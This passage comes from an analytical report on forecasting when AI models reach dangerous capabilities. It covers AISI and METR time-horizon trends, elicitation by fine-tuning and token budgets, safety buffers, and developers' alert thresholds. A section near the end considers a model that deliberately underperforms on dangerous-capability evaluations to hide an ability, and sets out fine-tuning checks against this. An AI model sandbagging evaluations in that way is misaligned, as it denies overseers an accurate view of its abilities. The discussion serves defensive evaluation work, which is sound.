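Here $C$ is the pretraining computation of the original model, $y_0$ is the lowest value of the boundary, $h$ is how far it can rise, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A boundary suits this purpose better than an average because a developer needs to know what someone could get out of a model, rather than how a typical fine-tuned version performs.

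The researchers then tested whether a boundary fitted to one period still held for models released in the next. If it does, about 2% of the newer models should exceed it. On four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the share stayed between zero and 4%. Too many newer models exceeded the boundary on difficult mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

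Hacking probably resembles mathematics more than general knowledge in this respect, because a program can check whether an exploit works, so reinforcement learning can easily improve the skill. If so, a boundary fitted to last year's models would be too low for this year's. The stability test was also fairly undemanding, since it covered periods of a few months and only amounts of computation that both periods had in common. It shows how long a boundary lasts, but not whether it holds for larger models.

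An evaluator can at least notice when a boundary goes out of date, because a rising share of new models will be above it. That rise is a sign that training methods have improved and that forecasts based on computation alone need revising.

### AISI's revised doubling times

AISI has used time horizons to track hacking ability, and its estimates changed quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It gave an upper bound of roughly eight months for the doubling time. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The two estimates cover different periods, which probably explains part of the difference.

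The new estimate looked reliable. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both of AISI's trends.

A crude forecast shows roughly how large the error is. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That task length would have to double 4.9 times to reach eight hours.

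| Assumed doubling time | Predicted date for an 80% horizon of eight hours |
|---|---|
| 8 months | December 2028 |
| 4.7 months | August 2027 |

In May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more. That result is compatible with a model that can solve as few as 61% of similar tasks, so it doesn't establish that Mythos Preview had an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability. AISI also did not present its fitted curves as predictions. But a government that had planned its defences around either date would have had much less time than it expected.

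Software forecasts were also too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted the longest 50% horizon that models would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured at the time was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She raised her median to 24 hours in case recent growth was faster than that trend, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means about 40 hours, models had reached her 80th percentile by November.

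*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, reported that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace reported in November, so the slowdown has not yet come.

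### The scale was smooth, but its slope changed

In both cases, the measure worked as its designers intended. Scores rose with every generation, with no long stretch at zero, and models were visibly approaching longer tasks. But the assumption that the next year would have the same slope as the last was wrong. The forecast lead time is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time, so halving the doubling time also halves the remaining warning.

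Ordinary error bars don't cover the risk that a new training method will change the slope for everyone at once. AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months reflects how much the estimate depended on any one past model. It doesn't indicate whether future models will follow the same trend, because it was calculated only from models that were part of that trend.

AI may also be speeding up its own development, in which case the slope would keep changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR acknowledged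 that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't fully weigh it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic has nonetheless tied one of its capability thresholds to the rate of progress.

Even mild acceleration matters over several doublings. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take 16 months instead of 20, and ten take 26 instead of 40. During the first year, an evaluator would struggle to tell this acceleration from a steady trend, because the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in each model's horizon.

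### What a single number hides

Pooling makes a score smoother partly by averaging away differences between skills, and one of those skills may be the dangerous one. METR's 2024 protocol contains two hypothetical models that make the problem plain:

| Human time for the task | First model's success | Second model's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
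| 15 to 60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4 to 16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16 to 64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64 to 256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Overall score | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

The first model's score is almost three times the second's, but it fails all of the longest tasks, which include finding a flaw in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet. The second model succeeds on a fifth of the tasks at that level. A threshold of five hours would wrongly trigger safeguards for the first model and not the second.

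An index made from many benchmarks has the same weakness. If a model's score on one virology test rises from 10% to 80% while its scores on 19 other tests stay the same, its average goes up by only 3.5 points, which looks like routine progress. Item response theory partly fixes this because it predicts each model's score on each benchmark. In the example of models A, B and C, it predicts 12% for model A on benchmark Y. If A actually scored 60%, the index would hardly change if it included many other results, but the 48-point gap would be a clear reason to investigate.

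Dangerous skills advance at different times. AISI reports that in early 2024, models first beat biology PhDs on its open-ended biology questions but completed only just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. A warning based on the average of the two would have come too late for biological knowledge and too early for hacking. METR expects that time horizons span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, even where growth rates are similar.

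General scales also lean towards tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A rating with so few levels is closer to an all-or-nothing metric than to a time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that call for judgment to remain hard to establish.

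In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in real jobs. He converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons at 80% reliability, which were 33 times as long as the horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Inferring the horizons instead of measuring them adds error, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

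This applies to some dangerous tasks more than others. Someone breaking into a computer network can usually tell at once whether it has worked, as in a benchmark, and AISI's Zero Energy result suggests that skill on long cyber tasks carries over to at least one hardened network. Someone developing a pathogen may wait weeks for an ambiguous laboratory result. An index dominated by programming and mathematics is therefore probably a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk, and could lead to a false alarm about biological risk.

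In 2024, METR hoped to replace its single score with separate ones for different kinds of risk, such as social engineering and software development. Each score would be more relevant but based on fewer tasks. For example, AISI's cyber scale tracks a specific harm more closely than any general index does, but it has six tasks at the task lengths that now matter most, and only a few of those have human baselines.

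## Making an ability show earlier through stronger elicitation

Every trend in model scores depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting good results from a model. It can include better prompts, software tools, extra training on similar tasks, or a higher token limit. Evaluators can gain lead time by giving today's model more help than its users have. If that help makes up for roughly the weaknesses that the next round of training will remove, the results will resemble what the next model will do with ordinary help.

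### Full measurement and preview

Elicitation also has the more basic use of measuring the present model's full ability. Suppose a model breaks into 2% of simulated networks with a plain prompt, 15% with tools that a competent attacker could assemble, and 40% after the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) on thousands of worked examples of attacks. If outsiders can't fine-tune the model, 15% measures the present danger and 40% is a preview of what later models may do without fine-tuning. If the model is open-weight, anyone with suitable data can fine-tune it, so 40% measures the present danger and gives no advance warning.

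Many published scores are lower than the same model could get with stronger elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed about 33% of the bugs with a simple scaffold (a scaffold is the program that passes messages to a model and runs its commands) and 62% with the best public one. They forecast that models would reach 90% in January 2028 with the simple scaffold and in March 2026, 22 months earlier, with the best ones. On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, the difference was only six months, probably because people had put less work into scaffolds for it. These dates are rough, since the 95% interval for the March 2026 forecast spanned almost two years.

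More computation at test time can also substitute for more training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on graduate-level science questions. Models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with about 111,000. The article estimates that making up for this tenfold difference in training takes about 25 times as much computation at test time, though the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. At best, then, a test with 14 to 25 times the usual tokens would preview the abilities of a model with ten times the training computation. A developer whose training computation grows fourfold a year would reach that level in about 20 months.

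The actual advance warning is probably shorter for dangerous tasks, because scores stop rising after some number of tokens and larger models tend to gain more from each extra token on hard problems. On a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI open-weight models gained about five times as much per token as the smaller one. No token budget would have made the smaller model's performance an accurate guide to the larger model's.

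Testing with a high budget also gives advance warning because prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one general index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though another way of averaging the data gives 27. At those rates, an attempt that costs $1,000 today would cost $14 to $37 a year from now. An evaluator who pays the $1,000 learns what many more people will soon be able to afford to do, even if nobody trains a better model.

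An evaluator can also make an ability show earlier by using a less demanding task. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it did well on analogies earlier in training when it chose between answers than when it had to produce one. In a hacking test, the evaluator could likewise ask a model to pick the flawed function from a list before asking it to find the flaw unaided.

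### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can produce a numerical forecast even when every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, described accuracy as a flat line that bends upwards once pretraining loss $L$ falls below a point $E$:

$$\text{accuracy} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

$B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ the slope after the bend. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a task, the bend moved to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed. More examples moved it further. They fitted the movement with what they call an emergence law:

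$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. To forecast the bend without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

Take an invented task with $k = 0.04$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.93$, using natural logarithms:

| Examples | Loss at which models begin to succeed |
|---|---|
| 10,000, by fine-tuning | 2.30 |
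| 1,000, by fine-tuning | 2.21 |
| 300, by fine-tuning | 2.16 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.99 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.10 can observe the first three bends in saved copies of that model and extrapolate to the fourth, at 1.99, while the model still fails every ordinary test. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, getting from 2.10 to 1.99 takes nearly three times the computation.

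Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Then they left out the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method could still forecast the loss, counting a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true value.

| Task | Error using all the 3-billion copies | Furthest successful forecast, in computation |
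|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 0.064 | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.003 | 1.9 times ahead |

For a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, these leads amount to roughly six months to a year of warning. That is useful, and it comes in a case where most other methods fail. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the jump remained when the researchers scored models by log-probability, so a continuous metric would not have given the same warning.

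The forecasts are fragile, though. Under the same power law, an error of 0.1 at a loss near 2 corresponds to almost a threefold difference in computation, which is more than the lead on the last two tasks. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out just the final saved copy raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. An evaluator without the larger models could not have checked which forecast was accurate.

Changing the model's parameters seems to matter. On MMLU, neither extra worked examples in the prompt nor an automatically tuned prefix moved the bend much, but a very small parameter update moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Snell and colleagues tried at most five worked examples in that comparison and suggest that hundreds or thousands might move it further. Still, trying only a few better prompts may give an evaluator no early warning.

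They also made one forecast closer to the frontier at the time. On APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, the three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16%. The law predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so the prediction remains unchecked.

No one seems to have published an independent test of the emergence law since. Surveys by Berti and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues list it among forecasting methods, but that is not evidence that it works on current models. There is good reason to doubt that it would transfer unchanged. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, in *Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that developers increasingly include task-relevant data in pretraining, and that this distorts comparisons between models and claims about emergence. If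 a developer adds hacking exercises to the next model's training data, the ability may appear at a higher loss than the law predicts, making the warning late.

Long tasks are another problem. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning will help less when a model must combine many skills, as an agent does. An evaluator would also need at least a few hundred examples of the dangerous task, which are as hazardous to write and store as the reference solutions for log-likelihood tests.

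### How success grows with the token budget

Raising the token limit needs no dangerous training data. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation ran its own private hacking tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Because that much text exceeds any model's context window, the software periodically replaced older material with a summary.

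At AISI, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens:

$$\text{success} \approx a + b \log_2 T$$

$T$ is the token limit, and each doubling of it adds about $b$ percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the higher limits than older ones did. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense comes mainly from running many tasks many times.

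A token limit hides an agent's ability to do the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a human expert would take. No model finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 2 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions for even the most capable model.

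The effect varies a great deal between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised budgets above the usual published limits on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
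| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small partly because its usual limit was already high. HealthBench is stronger evidence that a larger budget may not help, since over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. If so, a higher budget would give better early warning for hacking than for biology. But it doesn't always help with hacking either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on Cybench.

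Feedback also helps elicit an ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. Such feedback is realistic for a network break-in, because the attacker can see whether a command worked.

A larger budget can also change which skill looks strongest. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gave one model 180 minutes instead of 45 to write training tasks for other models, and the model's overall score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The weakest of its three categories gained the most, rising from 0.06 to 0.44, but remained the weakest. The category that had been strongest fell to second. A very low score on one skill may therefore reflect too little time more than a lack of ability.

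Some of the gain from a long run may come simply from making more attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that, after a few rounds of summarising, agents improved no faster than if they had started afresh many times and kept the best attempt. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. So an evaluator with a fixed amount of computation should try more than one way of dividing it into sessions.

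### How a low budget delays the alert

Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and sets an alert threshold at 20% success on a set of hacking tasks. Model B's success rates, 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, come from an illustration by AISI. The other two models are invented.

| Model | Gain per doubling of tokens | Success at 2 million tokens | Success at 50 million tokens |
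|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 1% | 6% |
| B | 5.4 points | 5% | 30% |
| C | 8 points | 22% | 59% |

Model B triggers the alert under the high token limit, but under the low limit, the alert doesn't come until model C, six months later. By then the warning may be worthless, because model C already succeeds on most tasks when it has enough tokens.

The low-budget scores also make the change look more abrupt than it was. They go from 1% to 5% to 22%, while the high-budget scores already rise substantially between A and B. An evaluator who can't run every task at the high limit could run a random sample at that limit, since even a few successes beyond the low limit would show that the score was still rising at that point.

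AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure starts high because no attempt succeeds, then falls, then rises again as attempts that will never succeed run longer. The budget with the lowest cost per success is what an economical attacker would spend. For advance warning, the evaluator should test well beyond that budget, because the first successes at a new ability are likely to be expensive.

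### Why results at different budgets don't form one trend

A trend that mixes results from different token limits shows progress that didn't happen, as with the step scores on The Last Ones. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14, which is about 2.8 doublings with the same models.

AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its cyber trend for this reason, though it knew that the limit understated what models could do. Without the limit, models would also have failed too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

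However, a fixed low token limit distorts the trend's slope as well as its level, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The news site The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. If a dangerous task is four doublings away, the higher-limit trend puts it five to seven months off, and the lower-limit trend nine to twelve.

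McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a large shared range. An efficient way to do this, which *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also favours, is to run the model once with a high limit and then calculate what the score would have been if the run had stopped earlier. One set of runs then gives results for every lower limit, so the evaluator can extend the old trend and begin a new one at the same time. The match is imperfect if the model adjusts its pace to its limit.

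To be comparable, results must also use the same rules for counting success. *CT0* (2026) points out that the best of several long attempts can't be plotted on the same axis as a single attempt at a fixed budget. METR (2026) goes further and treats ability as a curve of score against expenditure instead of a single number.

The same token limit may be tighter on longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates cost increases that come from models attempting longer tasks from those that come from using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Evaluators could keep the limit from tightening as tasks get longer by setting it at the same fraction of the human cost for every task. The trend would then depend on wages and token prices, so they would need to hold those constant.

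### Improvements that arrive after the test

Even a thorough test of a model can be outdated a few weeks later, because people can use a new scaffold with existing models immediately, without a training run that might prompt a new evaluation. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models with better scaffolds improved markedly on private hacking challenges where success had stayed near zero. Both the models and the scaffolds had changed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

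Developers also keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview outperformed the first on both cyber ranges, and AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a testing schedule tied to release names would have missed the change.

A developer should therefore record the checkpoint, scaffold, tools and token limit with every result, and retest when any of them changes substantially. It can also make its safety buffer large enough to allow for some improvement between tests.

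### When a model underperforms on purpose

Most of these methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model that recognised a dangerous-capability evaluation and deliberately failed could keep its success rate at zero over thousands of attempts, stop at an early step of every long task, and waste whatever tokens the evaluator gave it. The trend would look flat or reassuringly gradual. The ability would then appear all at once when the model had a reason to use it, even though the ability itself had not changed.

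Fine-tuning is a useful check because it doesn't depend on asking the model to do its best. The evaluator trains a copy on correct solutions, or rewards it for successful attempts, and tests it again on new tasks. If a few examples produce a large improvement, the model may have had the ability already. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms, and that earlier fine-tuning can hide an ability in a way that simple changes to the model easily reverse. Neither finding shows that the check would work on a model that chose to hide an ability.

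The result can also be hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 solved exercises raise a small model's success rate from 3% to 5%, and a larger model's from 3% to 60%. The larger model may already have had the ability without showing it, or it may just learn faster. Berti and colleagues note the same uncertainty about the emergence law, since nobody knows whether fine-tuning unlocks an existing ability or makes the ability arrive sooner. The distinction may not matter much for forecasting the next model, but it determines whether the developer has months to prepare for the present model's ability or is already late.

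If fine-tuning doesn't raise a model's score, the model may still have the ability, because the training examples may have been too few or too unlike the test. To check the procedure, an evaluator can train another copy of the model to deliberately fail a harmless task it is known to do well, then see whether the same fine-tuning restores its score.

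## Setting alert thresholds and safety buffers

Once evaluators have a score they trust, the developer must decide how far below the capability threshold to set the alert threshold. This gap, called the safety buffer, has to be large enough that models don't reach the capability threshold before evaluators run the next test and the developer then builds safeguards.

### How large a buffer has to be

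Suppose the measured ability doubles every $T$ months and the alert threshold is $n$ doublings below the capability threshold. The developer tests its models every $I$ months, and safeguards take $P$ months to build. The buffer is large enough if

$$nT \geq I + P$$

The whole interval between tests counts toward the safety buffer because a model may pass the alert threshold the day after a test, and nobody will know until the next one.

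A developer that tests every six months and needs six months to prepare safeguards may need up to 12 months of warning. If its buffer is two doublings and the doubling time is eight months, AISI's first estimate for cyber tasks, the buffer lasts 16 months, which leaves four to spare. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the buffer lasts only 9.4 months. In the worst case, the developer then sees the alert with 3.4 months left and finishes its safeguards 2.6 months late. If the model is equally likely to pass the alert threshold at any point between two tests, the safeguards will be ready in time in 57% of cases.

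The last column below gives the alert threshold that would provide the full 12 months if the capability threshold were success on tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The bottom row uses the pace reported in November for METR's general time horizon.

| Doubling time | Two doublings last | Left for preparation, at worst | Alert threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 10 months | 14 hours |
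| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 3.4 months | 6.8 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 1.2 months | 4.0 hours |

If a developer set its alert at 14 hours when the doubling time was eight months and never updated it, it would have about seven months of lead time once the doubling time fell to 4.7 months. Six of those seven months could pass before the next test.

Testing every three months would reduce the requirement from 12 months to nine, which just fits within 9.4. Building the safeguards before any alert would help more, because it would remove the six months of preparation from the requirement, but the developer would be paying for protection it might not need for years.

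### What the calculation leaves out

Some models are far ahead of the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line that earlier models had followed since early 2025. A jump of that size can shorten the lead time by seven months. In the example, 16 months would become nine and 9.4 months would become 2.4, so a developer that needs 12 months would be late at either pace.

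Measurement error can be as large as the buffer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of METR's interval for the time horizon was 2.3 doublings above the central estimate. A model that seemed to be two doublings below a threshold could therefore already have crossed it. The developer could set off the alert when the upper end of the interval, rather than the central estimate, reaches the threshold. But with the same relative uncertainty, a 10-hour alert would then go off for a model measured at two hours, and there would be many more false alarms.

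Preparation can also take longer than planned, or fail without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A developer that allows six months to build a safeguard should add time to check that it works.

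Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a theoretical model of this kind of monitoring in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024). In their simulations, testing fails when evaluators underestimate the danger or notice late that an AI model has crossed a threshold. They trace both failures to uncertainty about how abilities grow and to competition between developers. The theoretical model uses no data from real AI systems, so its value is in separating the two kinds of error, which need different remedies.

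If weak elicitation makes every horizon look half as long as it is, the alert comes one doubling late, which is 4.7 months at the faster pace. Better elicitation would fix this, but more frequent tests with the same weak elicitation would not. More frequent tests would help if the scores were instead right on average but noisy. Suppose a test has only a 70% chance of showing that a model has passed the alert threshold. Then 30% of the time the developer waits another six months. A model that passed the alert threshold just after one test and was missed by the next would cross the capability threshold before the test after that, because 12 months is longer than the 9.4 months between the two thresholds.

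### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has the clearest published version of an alert threshold. It calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to one. For each level, Google sets an alert threshold meant to go off if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The time between full assessments is the test interval in the formula above. The alert threshold can take into account expert judgment as well as test scores.

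Google may also test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up so much that the buffer is no longer adequate. Its evaluators try to give a model the tools and computation that people are likely to combine with it later, so the score includes some of the preview of later capabilities that strong elicitation provides.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes stronger security or limits on use. But if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may respond by updating the alert threshold. This is sensible when passing a test turns out to be easier than causing the harm it was meant to represent. However, an outsider who hears that Google has moved an alert threshold can't tell whether the test was flawed or the company dismissed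 a valid warning.

Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it decides whether the model has changed enough to need another. The time between assessments therefore depends on Google's release schedule and its judgment. Google doesn't give a size for the buffer or a fixed number of months between assessments, so nobody outside the company can check whether the lead time is long enough.

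Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that may appear at lower levels of ability than the critical ones. Each tracked level is a separate threshold with proportionate safeguards, so its main purpose is not to warn of the critical level above it. Still, a developer that has to protect a model at the lower level will already have done some of the work needed when a later model reaches the higher one. Google has defined tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI research and misalignment, but not yet for cyberattacks, where AISI and others had to revise their forecasts most sharply.

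The preparation time may be the weakest part of the scheme. Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches a capability level, but says it may not choose specific ones until the model gets there, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Waiting until then would waste part of the lead time.

### Risk tiers at OpenAI and in the European Union

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI sets "indicator" thresholds for its automated tests in advance. A score above an indicator threshold suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold, and specialists then investigate in more depth.

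An indicator threshold is closer to detection than to advance warning because it applies to the model being tested, not a later one. The High rating can serve as a warning of Critical, but that warning has no fixed length. In cybersecurity, it lasted one model generation, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin that allows for the limits of their tests and for improvements made after testing. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and justify the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points defined,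 for example, by elapsed time or training computation.

These rules cover most of what the lead-time calculation needs. The required forecast is unusual, and without it a company could set tiers without stating how soon it expects to pass them. But the Code lets each company choose the size of its margin, so one signatory could choose a margin of one doubling and another a margin of three, with equally careful justifications.

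### How Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer

Anthropic once used a numerical buffer. Its September 2023 policy required tests to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines effective compute as a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms. If better algorithms make a model perform as if it had been trained with four times the computation, its effective compute has quadrupled.

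If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer guarantees a test before the threshold, with a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months and a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. A developer that only just missed the alert at one test would therefore have 2.2 months left after the next. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, it would have 1.1 months. Tests scheduled by effective compute come sooner when progress accelerates, but engineers still need just as long to build safeguards.

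Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the needed buffer confidently. In one field, its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic (2026) records that its staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead. They thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

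The company also lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they would rather have improved the tests. In the model by Bova and colleagues, it accepted more lag in exchange for less bias. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast capabilities grow. With a buffer of two doublings and six months of preparation, a three-month interval still works at a doubling time of 4.7 months, but a six-month interval does not.

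Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran comprehensive tests once effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. It aimed to finish each round within about a month, so the lead-time total should include that month too. Evaluators also had to forecast informally how the model would do on the same tasks by the next round.

Two other features of that version made up for some of the missing buffer. The first was a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic treated reaching it as a sign that a model might be approaching its thresholds for automated AI research, and would then start testing for those thresholds. The second was a rule that Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was comfortably below it. This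 rule protects against unclear evaluation results, but it leaves no time to prepare because the safeguards are due at once.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, replaces the test triggers with a publishing schedule. Anthropic issues a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months, and each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The latest comprehensive public account can therefore be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Exceptional cases require faster publication. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly.

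Anthropic has also changed how it plans to respond to a warning. Under version 2.2, it would pause training or withdraw a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.4 separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits to delay mainly where Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards themselves. The company argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but the change makes an alert less valuable, because a developer that has run out of lead time may now continue instead of pausing.

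### A threshold based on the rate of progress

Version 3.4 defines its capability threshold for automated research partly by the speed of AI progress. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities were improving twice as fast as during the fastest extended progress seen before AI contributed significantly to the research. This second test also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase and that progress seemed likely to accelerate further.

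Anthropic checks for a change of speed with its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the calculation. Analysts choose an earlier model as a breakpoint, fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divide the slopes:

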